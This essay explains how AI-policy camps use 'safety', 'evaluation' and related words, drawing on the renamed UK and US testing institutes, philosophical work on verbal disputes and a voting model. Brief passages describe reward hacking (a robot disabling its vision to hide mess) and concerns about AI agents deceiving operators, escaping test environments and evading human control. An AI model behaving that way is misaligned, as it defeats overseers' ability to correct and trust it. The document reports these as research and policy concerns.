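# What different camps in AI policy mean by safety, security, evaluation and transparency

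## The words, the camps and the government institutes

People who disagree about most things in AI policy propose laws and public bodies in the name of safety, security, evaluation or transparency. They often use the same word but do not always mean the same measures. Depending on the speaker, "safety" or "evaluation" can mean protection from discrimination, prevention of a catastrophe, defence against a foreign rival or help for a country's own companies.

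A legislator, a civil rights lawyer, a biosecurity researcher and an intelligence official could all sign a demand for "mandatory evaluation of AI models" while having different tests in mind. The legislator may be thinking of something like the plan that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Commerce Committee, released in October 2026. Under that plan, as Roll Call reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), government and outside groups would test the most advanced models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers meet federal standards. The civil rights lawyer expects a test of whether a system treats groups of people differently, such as whether software that ranks job applicants marks women down. The biosecurity researcher wants to know whether a model can help someone with modest training make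 a dangerous pathogen, which it might do even if it passed the lawyer's test. The intelligence official wants to know how American models compare with Chinese ones, and whether the Chinese ones contain back doors.

None of the four is confused. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) puts both the lawyer's test and the biosecurity researcher's test under "evaluation", so this broad use of the word isn't new. But a law that said only "mandatory evaluation" would please all four people at first, and they would disagree once somebody had to write the test.

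A policy's *label* is the word or name under which people propose it. Its *content* is what it does in practice: who must do what, about which harm, by what measure, and what follows from the result. "Mandatory evaluation" is a label. A hypothetical example of its content is a rule that a developer must give a government laboratory access to a model before release, and that the laboratory must measure how much the model helps non-experts with a fixed set of virology tasks. If the model scored above a certain level, the developer could not release it. Every part of this rule could be different. A rule about hiring would need a different method, different experts and probably different timing, since discrimination often shows up only once people are using a system. Without the limit on release, nobody would have to act on the laboratory's report.

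Real proposals tend to settle some of these points and leave others for later. Cantwell's framework is fairly definite about the harm, which includes loss of human control and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaping developers' test environments. It assigns the writing of standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, and leaves NIST to work out the measure. On consequences, a committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement "will have to come out during discussions" and might involve civil or criminal penalties. The same aide thought that testing a model's ability to design a biological weapon might need national-security expertise, while an outside tester might be well placed to check whether AI agents deceive their operators. So even within one senator's framework,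 "testing" covers at least two tests run by different people. The civil rights lawyer would also find the use of AI in "consequential decisions" in the framework, but as a separate topic from the safety of the most advanced models.

Labels and contents can also change independently. A *renaming* is a change of label, whether or not the content changes with it, and a *redefinition* is a change of content under the same label. The British government's testing body began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and was renamed twice that year, first to the Frontier AI Taskforce and then to the AI Safety Institute. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, judged that the body's purpose had stayed the same throughout. If that is right, only the label changed. Redefinitions are harder to spot because the label stays the same.

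### Four camps

A *camp* is a loose group of people and organisations that share a main worry or aim about AI. Four camps matter most to how these words are used.

The *rights and fairness camp* is mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy, labour and other harms that people already suffer. Its members focus on how employers, lenders, police forces and welfare offices use AI to make decisions about people, who often cannot find out why a decision went against them. The American Civil Liberties Union belongs to this camp, as does the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect people and society. In 2023 the UK government named the institute among the organisations whose work it would build on in its own tests of societal harm, which were to cover privacy, biased outputs and "systemic discrimination". Someone in this camp can accept that future systems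 may be dangerous and still object when a government spends its whole testing budget on those future dangers.

Members of the *catastrophic-risk camp* worry that people could deliberately use AI to kill very large numbers of people, and that AI systems could escape human control by deceiving their operators, copying themselves to other machines or working around attempts to stop them. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, are two of the camp's better-known organisations. Both worries lead the camp to want tests before release, since a society cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster it does not recover from. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its co-signers wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential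 risks to humanity". An existential risk is one that threatens human survival or would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

The *national-security camp* is mainly concerned with hostile states, criminals and the country's strategic position. It sees AI as something an enemy might use or steal. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), analysts at the Congressional Research Service, who brief the US Congress, interpret an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new avenue of attack. The order's stated policy is to harden government and private computer systems against outside threats and to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (Federal Register, 2026). Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, clearly belongs to this camp. The president chose him to lead a new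 group on AI that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary, as Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

The *industry-growth camp* wants fast development, wide adoption and a large share of the world market. Its members consider delay a harm because people must go without useful products while they wait. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, expressed this view in June 2025 when he complained that censorship and regulation had for too long gone on "under the guise of national security", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reports. Trump's order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by crediting American leadership to the industry's talent and to a refusal to hold it back with "overly burdensome regulation". Members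 of this camp can still support testing. A firm that sells to banks or hospitals benefits from measurements its customers trust, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has asked policymakers to give the American government's testing institute more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Many people belong to more than one camp. The biosecurity researcher in the opening example probably does, since a terrorist with a pathogen is both a mass-casualty risk and a national-security threat. The June 2026 order combines the growth camp's dislike of regulation with the security camp's fear of theft. Brad Carson is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the letter about existential risk. A year before the letter, he said in the group's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that "innovation and security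 must go hand in hand". The leadership of Britain's AI Security Institute is even more mixed. Its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, its chief technology officer led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chair is a technology investor. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned publicly about losing control of AI, sits on its advisory board. The camps are still useful categories, because a person's main worry is a fair guide to what they will take a word to mean when nobody has specified it.

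### Frontier models and the institutes that test them

Most of the recent argument is about *frontier models*. A model is the program that results from training on large amounts of data, and a frontier model is a general-purpose one at or near the limit of what any current model can do. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones overtake it. Governments single these models out partly because one model can write software, explain laboratory methods and hold a conversation, so no regulator of a single product covers it, and partly because even the developers learn much of what a model can do only by testing it. Some frontier developers keep their models on their own servers. Others release "open-weight" models, publishing the numbers that make up the trained program, so anyone can run a copy and nobody can recall it. Many harmful AI systems are far from the frontier. Software that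 ranks job applicants can be old, simple and discriminatory, and a law about frontier models alone may not cover it.

A *government AI institute* is a public body whose technical staff test models and write guidance for others who build or test them. The British one, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff, and that it tests leading systems before and after release. The American one is part of NIST and has $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of the British budget. Its tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, comparing American systems with those of adversaries, and helping industry to develop voluntary standards. In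 April 2026, for example, its staff evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced a draft for public comment in November, is an example of its guidance. "Uplift" is how much more a person can do with a model than without it, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new term for AI.

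Such institutes usually have no power to block a release. When the UK government founded its institute, ministers said that it was not a regulator, would not be responsible for release decisions and would not try to declare any system "safe". The American institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Trump's June 2026 order only encouraged developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were considering something much stronger. Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that they wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to stop unsafe models, in a draft that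 would also override state AI laws. Without the power to stop a model, an institute that finds a serious problem can tell the company and ministers but cannot make them act.

The two institutes have gone by these names:

- **November 2023, Britain:** AI Safety Institute, launched on 2 November, as the government announced in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.
- **2023, United States:** AI Safety Institute, a creation of the Biden administration.
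- **February 2025, Britain:** AI Security Institute, the new name in The Independent's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*.
- **June 2025, United States:** Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) covered at the time.
- **Autumn 2026, United States:** Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a presidential order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence", which officials summarise in the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*.

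Whatever they are called, these institutes would be natural places to carry out a law on evaluation, and quite different groups have been asking for one. Twenty organisations signed the September letter to the Senate. They included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, but also Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, Common Cause, which campaigns on elections and government ethics, and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and children. Together with Americans for Responsible Innovation, they asked for independent evaluations of advanced models and for audits that companies could not refuse. The signatories agreed that testing should be compulsory, that companies should not judge their own models, and that the danger they were addressing was catastrophic. They had not settled which tests an evaluator should run, what result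 would count as failure, or whether failure should keep a model off the market, and a consumer group and an organisation worried about human extinction might well disagree on those points.

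## How one word can win agreement among people who want different things

The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September may agree because they share an idea of what a good evaluation would show, even if they weigh its parts differently. Or a consumer group and an organisation worried about extinction may be using the same word for different things. In the first case they can argue productively about evaluation for a long time, whereas in the second they have been discussing different things and may not have noticed.

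### A shared idea or only a shared word

The philosopher W. B. Gallie observed in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people keep arguing about what counts as art, democracy or a Christian life even after somebody points out that they use these terms differently. He thought these disputes could be perfectly respectable, although no argument would ever settle them.

His main illustration is an imaginary sport, something like skittles, with no points, no judges and no end of season. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for spin. "The champions" means the team that plays best, and each team's supporters call their own side the champions while trying to win over the undecided. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Supporters of the other teams can admit this and still deny that it plays best, because the dispute is over how much speed or direction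 should count.

Gallie drew five defining conditions from this example. People use an essentially contested concept to credit someone with a valued achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can rank in different orders without absurdity. The achievement is "open", meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it in ways nobody can specify in advance. Finally, each side knows that others contest its use of the word and partly understands their criteria, so it uses the word both to attack their use and to defend its own.

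A concept could meet all five conditions even if its users were merely confused. The fans of the fast team and the fans of the straight team might admire different skills and mistakenly think that they are competing for one title. Gallie therefore added two conditions. First, all the users must trace the concept back to an original example whose authority they accept, such as an earlier team that everyone agrees showed how to play. Second, it must be plausible that their continuing rivalry sustains or develops the original achievement as well as anything could.

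Democracy was one of Gallie's real examples. Some people put the majority's power to remove a government first, others equal access to office, and others continuous participation by citizens. All say their idea of democracy comes from a long tradition of revolts against inequality. Gallie was much less sure that democracy met his last condition, and asked whether the rivalry over the word might simply worsen conflicts between nations.

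"Evaluation" doesn't fit this account well. Calling something an evaluation doesn't praise it, since a careless evaluation is still an evaluation. The camps' tests also lack a common origin. A bias audit owes more to employment discrimination law, and a search for back doors owes more to intelligence work. The word is more like "inspection". Restaurant inspectors and arms inspectors do different jobs without arguing over what inspection really is, and they would come into conflict only if a government could fund just one of them. "Safety" is a better candidate for Gallie's list, because calling a system safe praises it.

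Gallie's fifth condition also requires every side to know that others use the word differently. People who sign a broad demand may not know this, or may prefer not to ask. His account suggests there would be open and lasting argument, which is roughly what happens after a coalition has won and must decide what it meant. But his account doesn't explain why there is so little argument beforehand.

### Taking the word away

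The American philosopher William James told of some people arguing about whether a man who walks round a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

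Chalmers turned this into a general test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The parties stop using the suspect word, then look for a part of the original dispute that they can state without it and still disagree about. If they find one, their disagreement was at least partly about the world, and otherwise it was probably about what the word means. For questions like "What is X?", Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own term, X1 and X2, and asking whether the two sides disagree about either of them.

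He also notes that agreement can be merely verbal. Two people can accept the same sentence because they understand a word in it differently. So it makes sense to apply the test to agreements too, by banning the word and checking whether the two people still agree.

Suppose people have to restate "AI models should be evaluated" without the word "evaluated". Chalmers recommends barring undisputed synonyms, so "test", "assess" and "audit" are barred too. The civil rights lawyer now has to say that employers should drop software that ranks women below equally qualified men. The biosecurity researcher wants companies to hold back any model that greatly helps untrained people grow a dangerous virus. The intelligence official wants the government to know about back doors in Chinese models and how far those models trail American ones. An executive at an AI company wants NIST to publish a voluntary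 method for measuring accuracy, so that hospitals and banks will trust what they buy.

If we use subscripts to label these evaluation1 to evaluation4, each person can give an opinion on the other three. The lawyer may welcome evaluation2 so long as it doesn't use up the money for evaluation1. The official probably likes evaluation2 as well. The executive may well oppose both, because a finding from either could keep a product out of use. The four people seemed to agree, but their views on the four kinds of evaluation range from support to indifference to opposition.

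All four could probably still agree that people should know more about what these systems do, but nobody could write a rule from that. The letter to the Senate does much better on the test, because its signatories can still express everything they had agreed on without the word "evaluation".

Chalmers offers his test as a rule of thumb. Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, found problems with existing accounts of what makes a dispute merely verbal and proposed a new one. One known exception to Chalmers's test arises when a language has no other words for the point at issue. If a language has only one moral term, people barred from using it cannot state a moral disagreement, even though the disagreement is real. This is hardly a problem for "evaluation", which has many plainer substitutes.

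Chalmers also distinguishes cases in which the meaning of a word has practical consequences. What counts as murder or as a marriage is in one sense a verbal question, but the answer seriously affects people's lives. Similarly, if a statute required "evaluation", a company's legal duty would depend on what counted as one, so the lawyer and the executive could not dismiss their disagreement as a quibble.

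Gallie and Chalmers would probably disagree about some of Gallie's own examples. Chalmers lists "What is art?" and "What is justice?" among the questions especially likely to produce verbal disputes, though he grants that both debates are also partly substantive. Gallie thought such disputes were genuine. The test can help decide who is right in each case. Two citizens barred from using the word "democracy" can still disagree about whether frequent consultation makes up for having no way to vote a government out. They are disagreeing about what matters most in politics, which is the kind of dispute Gallie had in mind.

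### How people work together without agreeing

People can cooperate for years without agreeing on what the work is for. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) shows this through the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Annie Alexander, a rich amateur naturalist, paid for the museum and wanted to preserve a representative collection of Californian animals. Joseph Grinnell, its first director, wanted evidence for his theories about environment and evolution. The amateur collectors enjoyed their camping trips, the trappers wanted money, and the university wanted funding and prestige.

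Star and Griesemer's explanation relies partly on *boundary objects*, things that several groups use, loose enough for each group to adapt but stable enough for all of them to recognise. California was one. The collectors' maps of the state showed campsites and trails, while the biologists filled the same outline with shaded ecological zones. Star and Griesemer call this type "coincident boundaries", meaning a common outline with different contents. Four camps that each use the word "evaluation" for a different test are doing something similar.

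But the museum relied on standard methods as well as an outline. Grinnell required collectors to record the habitat and time of each capture in a standard notebook, and his rules were simple enough for people who knew little about evolutionary theory. Star and Griesemer treat these methods as the other half of the explanation, because they settled how people should work without settling why. Later users of the idea have concentrated on the flexible meaning and neglected how the work was organised, according to *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, a retrospective on the 1989 article.

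By that standard, a word in a bill provides only half of what the museum had. Lasting cooperation would also need something like Grinnell's notebook. For instance, developers might hand over a model under a common procedure that records its version and date. One team could then check that copy for bias and another could check it for knowledge of pathogens, without the two teams having to agree on which danger was worse.

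Constitutions present a similar puzzle, because people adopt them and live under them while disagreeing about what is good and right. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreement on abstract formulations, such as "freedom of speech", from agreement on particular doctrines and practices. He considers abstract agreement crucial to making a constitution and particular agreement crucial to life and law under an existing one.

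"Mandatory evaluation" is an abstract phrase, but people with different aims can also agree on something specific. The biosecurity researcher and the intelligence official may both want the virology test described above, one for fear of a terrorist and the other for fear of a hostile state. Their reasons differ, but a laboratory could start work on their instructions the next morning, which it could not do if told only that evaluation is mandatory. An abstract phrase is therefore likely to help a law pass, but the disagreement is likely to return when someone has to apply it.

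A phrase usually needs someone to promote it, too. In 2016 the policy scholars Béland and Cox described certain ideas as *coalition magnets*, giving sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity as examples. Such an idea must be open to several readings, and political entrepreneurs must use it to recruit supporters. The entrepreneurs reframe the idea, and people with standing in the policy process give it legitimacy. It then brings together groups that had been at odds or interests people who had no view before.

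Mohun Himmelweit and Lee (2022), in *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change*, applied this idea to childcare policy in four countries, using government documents, speeches and parliamentary debates. In Germany and South Korea, politicians presented childcare as an answer to several problems at once, and some conservatives who might have resisted it accepted it. In England the arguments were fragmented, and in Japan they were mostly about the low birth rate. The share of children under three in childcare rose from 17 to 38 percent in Germany between 2005 and 2018 and from 38 to 63 percent in South Korea between 2010 and 2018, but hardly changed in England.

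Japan's enrolment share doubled from 16 to 32 percent, so the enrolment figures alone are only modest evidence for the contrast with Germany. Mohun Himmelweit and Lee also point to lower spending per child in Japan. More importantly, the German and Korean supporters all wanted more childcare, though for different reasons. That is closer to the agreement on particulars that Sunstein describes than to agreement on a word that can mean four different tests, so their success is little evidence of whether a coalition for "evaluation" would hold once somebody chose the test.

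Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello, in *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas* (2024), compare two slogans of the European Commission. "Europe of Knowledge" helped to persuade member states that cooperation on education would serve their own interests. "Solidarity" drew attention to asylum at the EU's southern border but didn't win agreement on a new way of distributing asylum seekers, because governments distrusted what the Commission would mean by it in practice. The paper's explanation is that people accept a loose word more readily when they trust whoever will make it precise. This is plausible, though the paper offers the two cases as illustrations and not as a rigorous test.

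A word can remain popular even when a particular policy it was used to justify makes no progress. "Solidarity" still stayed in political use, and Béland and Cox (2024), in *How framing strategies foster robust policy ideas*, count both solidarity and sustainability among the ideas that became durable and attractive ways to justify proposals.

In research on organisations, the communication scholar Eisenberg argued in 1984 that clarity is often the wrong standard for people with several conflicting goals. He used the term *strategic ambiguity* for statements that work better because they can be read in more than one way. Such statements allow "unified diversity", in which people share a statement but hold different views, and they make change easier. They also reinforce what listeners already think of the speaker and preserve privileged positions. A trusted official can therefore announce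 "rigorous evaluation", let each listener supply the details, and remain free to decide what to do.

Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast research that treats ambiguity as a resource with research that treats it as a persistent obstacle to collective action. Interpretations of an ambiguous message can also vary less than they appear to. In one study described in the Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication*, employees understood ambiguous messages as their managers told them to instead of developing their own readings. Advocacy groups are freer than employees, who depend on their managers for a living. But once a government agency has authority over what "evaluation" means, a group that disagrees may have no alternative to the agency's definition.

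### Support for the label and support for the content

The two kinds of support can differ widely. Suppose a legislature has four camps. The rights and fairness camp has 30 percent of the votes, the catastrophic-risk camp 25, the national-security camp 25 and the industry-growth camp 20. Every member supports "evaluation of AI", so support for the label is 100 percent.

There are three options. The rights and catastrophic-risk camps, together 55 percent, support *bias audits*, the civil rights lawyer's kind of test. The catastrophic-risk and national-security camps, together 50 percent, support *catastrophe tests*, which measure whether a model can cause or assist mass harm. The national-security and industry-growth camps, together 45 percent, support *competitive assessments*, which compare domestic models with foreign ones. Only bias audits would pass with a simple majority, and none of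 the three would pass if a bill needed 60 percent, as most bills in the US Senate in effect do.

Supporters can try to get round this with a package. Whether it passes depends on how the camps treat the parts they didn't ask for. An easygoing camp votes for any package that contains something it backs, while a strict camp votes for a package only if it backs every part.

| What the bill contains | Votes if camps are easygoing | Votes if camps are strict |
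|---|---:|---:|
| Bias audits | 55% | 55% |
| Catastrophe tests | 50% | 50% |
| Competitive assessments | 45% | 45% |
| Bias audits and catastrophe tests | 80% | 25% |
| Catastrophe tests and competitive assessments | 70% | 25% |
| Bias audits and competitive assessments | 100% | 0% |
| All three | 100% | 0% |

The simplest way to win all the easygoing votes is to combine bias audits with competitive assessments and leave out catastrophe tests. The catastrophic-risk camp would vote for this package because it likes bias audits, even though nothing in the package addresses its main worry. This package is also the most fragile, because no camp backs both halves. If the industry-growth camp decided that compulsory bias audits were worse than no law, support would fall from 100 to 80 percent. If the rights camp then rejected competitive assessments as a subsidy for industry, support would fall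 to 50 percent.

The legislature could also leave the choice to an agency, as governments have in effect done with the British and American institutes. The bill would then require "evaluation by such methods as the agency considers appropriate". Suppose the agency can afford only one type of test. Compared with having no law, a camp gains 1 if the agency chooses a test it backs and loses *c* if the agency chooses any other. If the camp thinks the agency will choose a test it backs with probability *p*, it should support delegation when *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is one half, for example, the camp should support delegation when *p* is more than one in three.

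If all three tests are equally likely, the catastrophic-risk and national-security camps expect to gain from the bill, because each backs two of the three. The rights and industry-growth camps each back only one, so they have a one in three chance and just break even. Slight optimism would be enough to win their votes. The rights camp might give bias audits a 60 percent chance because it expects its allies to run the agency, while the industry-growth camp gives competitive assessments a 60 percent chance for the same reason. Both would then vote for the bill, though they can't both be right, because their estimates add up to more than 100 percent. A camp doesn't need optimism if an unwelcome test does it no harm (*c* is zero), because any chance of a welcome one is then worth having.

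The agency's new head then chooses which kind of assessment to require. If they choose competitive assessments, 45 percent of the legislature supports the policy. The rights and catastrophic-risk camps together hold 55 percent, which is enough to replace it by a simple majority. If replacing it takes 60 percent, they can't, and a test that could never have passed as a bill stays in place.

### How the word gets its content

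An agency head rarely settles everything in one decision. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, summarises research in which people deal with an ambiguous policy idea by defining it, deliberating over it or simply working with it. People would do all three with a law on evaluation, and much of the law's meaning could come from ordinary administrative work in which nobody discusses the word "evaluation".

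The statutory definition comes first. If "evaluation" means "any measurement of the performance, risks or effects of an AI system", every camp's test qualifies. But if the law covers only frontier models, the rights camp loses much of what it wanted before anyone designs a test. A losing camp has more power at this stage than at any later one. Its legislators can propose amendments or withhold their votes, and after the law passes it may be able to ask a court what the definition covers.

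Besides defining its terms, a law sets a mandate, which settles who must do what. If the law says an agency "shall" measure discrimination, legislators can hold officials to that duty, whereas "may" only gives the agency permission. A long list of things the agency may do can therefore please every camp on the day of the vote while leaving the director free to do only one of them. As with definitions, a camp can fight for its preferred verb in the legislature, but if it accepts "may", it has little to complain about afterwards.

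A limited budget narrows the choice further. Suppose the agency has $10 million a year, as the American institute does. If a study of volunteers doing laboratory work with and without a model costs $4 million and comparisons with foreign models cost $5 million, only $1 million remains for bias audits, although the law gives all three equal standing. Legislators can object each time they vote on the budget, but if they approve a single sum for "evaluation", the director decides how to divide it.

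Staff are harder to change than budgets. An agency full of virologists and former intelligence officers can't quickly start auditing hiring software, even if its director wants to, and people tend to propose work they know how to do. Legislators may be able to question or reject the director, and a losing camp may get a seat on an advisory board, but nobody outside the agency has a say in its routine hiring.

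Contracts with developers and outside testers determine what the staff can see and when. Two weeks of access before release may be enough to look for dangerous biological knowledge, but it doesn't help the rights camp much, because they need access after release. In the United States, a company that loses a bid for government work can formally protest, but a civil rights group that never bid generally can't, and advocates may not know what an agreement contains.

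The technical standard sets the measure and the pass mark. A standard that fails a model only if the model doubles a beginner's success rate would pass one that raises it by 90 percent. Standards bodies often ask for comments, as NIST did on its draft about uplift, so a losing camp can object again. But that camp needs people with the expertise to comment, and the agency has already chosen to measure uplift, so a comment that it should measure discrimination would be off topic. Star and Griesemer saw each of Grinnell's collecting protocols as a record of how he had reconciled conflicting groups. A testing standard can be a similar record if those groups took part in writing it.

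The last step is the rule on publication. If only the developer and ministers see the reports, a losing camp may never learn that the agency carried out no bias audits. The camp can ask a friendly legislator to demand the figures or file a request under freedom of information laws, though these often exempt trade secrets and security matters.

A camp therefore has the most power to object while the bill is still in the legislature, but that is also when it has the strongest reason to keep quiet, because a fight over the definition could break up the coalition. One compromise is to leave the word vague and give the law an expiry date. Suppose that in the invented legislature, the law comes up for renewal after the agency has spent four years on competitive assessments. Supporters of those assessments now have to win a new vote with everyone able to see what the word has meant in practice,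 and they have only 45 percent of the votes.

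## What "safety" covers

Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard in safety engineering, something is safe if it carries no intolerable risk. The size of a risk depends on both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) uses this definition in a critique of AI companies' safety frameworks. The definition works for ladders and railways because people broadly agree on which harms to count and regulators have decided how much risk to tolerate. AI policy has no agreed answer to either question, and "safety" has at least five meanings there, which differ in what the harm is, who suffers it and how to prevent it.

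### Five contents

In product law, a safe product is one that doesn't injure people. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 extends this idea to harms other than physical injury. An AI system counts as high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its purpose is to help with certain decisions about people, including hiring and lending. As in traditional product regulation, the maker has to assess the risks, document the system and show that it meets the requirements before selling it. The Act lists fundamental rights alongside health and safety, rather than as part of them, but uses the same procedure to protect all three.

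Other people count discrimination as a safety failure. The first principle of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was "Safe and Effective Systems". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) interprets safety in the Blueprint as the prevention of unintended harm through tight limits on the use of data, independent audits of AI companies, and action against discrimination and bias. Victims usually can't detect discrimination alone. A woman rejected by a hiring program sees only her own result, and somebody has to compare many applicants to find the pattern.

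Machine-learning researchers gave the word a more technical content. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used it for the prevention of accidents, in which a designer has one task in mind and the system does something harmful and unexpected. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
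- **Reward hacking:** its designers reward it for an office free of mess, so it switches off its own vision and sees none.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to tell rubbish from lost property, and people have time to check only a few of its choices.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits that worked in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

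Nobody in these examples intends harm, and the victim is whoever is nearby. Researchers study the problems through mathematics and experiment. One possible remedy for side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a crude penalty would make it resist every change, including those that other people make. Amodei and colleagues also supported work on privacy, security and fairness, but they treated it as separate. Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases to look for what the scheme leaves out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects more fundamentally to equating safety with a system doing what its designers intended, because a system can meet a well-meant specification perfectly and still hurt someone.

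The catastrophic-risk camp uses "safety" to cover threats to whole populations. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters that July, 70 percent agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), as did about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The statement doesn't contain the word "safety", so the polls measure how many people share the worry but not what they would take a safety law to mean.

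AI companies turn this worry into rules in documents they usually call frontier safety frameworks. A company tests whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks or escape human control, and promises extra safeguards if the model passes a set threshold. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, points out that most of these frameworks have no threshold for discrimination. An exception is the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework, which requires a review by an ethics committee for "unlawful discrimination at scale".

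Finally, internet companies have long had "trust and safety" teams that remove abusive posts. Here safety means keeping harmful material away from users, especially children, and protecting the people it targets. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 uses the word this way when it requires platforms to keep children from pornography and from content that encourages suicide. The usual methods are age checks, filters on a system's inputs and outputs, and training chatbots to refuse certain requests.

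A system can be safe in one of these ways and unsafe in another. Suppose a school buys a homework chatbot that refuses sexual requests and knows too little biology to help a terrorist, but gives lower marks to pupils who write in dialect. A child-protection officer and a biosecurity researcher would call it safe, but a civil rights lawyer wouldn't. Work on one kind of safety can also reduce another. Silva lists papers in which researchers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to align models with human wishes, harmed speakers of African American English.

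### From the cleaning robot to the 2023 summit

Amodei and colleagues thought that people could usefully discuss accidents without bringing in superintelligent machines, and that doing so often made the discussion too speculative. But philosophers and writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had already been warning about such machines for years, and both concerns came to be called "safety". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how, by 2022, another influential list of unsolved problems had added the monitoring of AI systems and "systemic safety", meaning the safety of the wider setting in which people use a system. The meaning of "accident" also narrowed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misuse, in which people cause harm deliberately, and from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. A robot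 hiding messes to earn its reward would have counted as an accident in 2016, but might now count as misalignment.

OpenAI has used "safety" in a similarly wide range of ways. According to *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), the company's website rarely mentioned safety between 2016 and 2018. In 2019 the word was mostly technical and referred to Safety Gym, a set of simulated training environments. Its use rose fivefold in 2023 and 2024, when it appeared in phrases about risk, governance and committees and came to cover related concerns that had previously had their own names. The industry-growth camp also has a commercial reason to like the word. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points agreed by researchers from many countries, cites business polling in which worries about safety and risk are a leading obstacle to adoption.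 Companies that sell AI can therefore want safety because it helps them win customers.

In the autumn of 2023, two governments adopted the language of safety. Britain held its AI Safety Summit at the start of November, and two days before it President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it is still a good example of how many concerns one document can group under a few words. In its purpose section, Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, put people out of work, stifle competition and threaten national security. He also wrote that responsible use could make the world more prosperous, productive, innovative and secure. The rights, national-security and industry-growth camps could each find their main concern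 within those few lines.

Loss of control, a concern of the catastrophic-risk camp, appears in the order's definitions, where one mark of an especially risky model is that it could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Only the first of the order's eight principles says that AI must be "safe and secure". That principle covers testing, biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and labels for AI-generated content, while separate principles cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The separation isn't complete, because the order's definition of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, includes a search for discriminatory outputs. The order also uses "safety" in older senses, once for hazards at work and once for mistakes in fields such as healthcare and transport.

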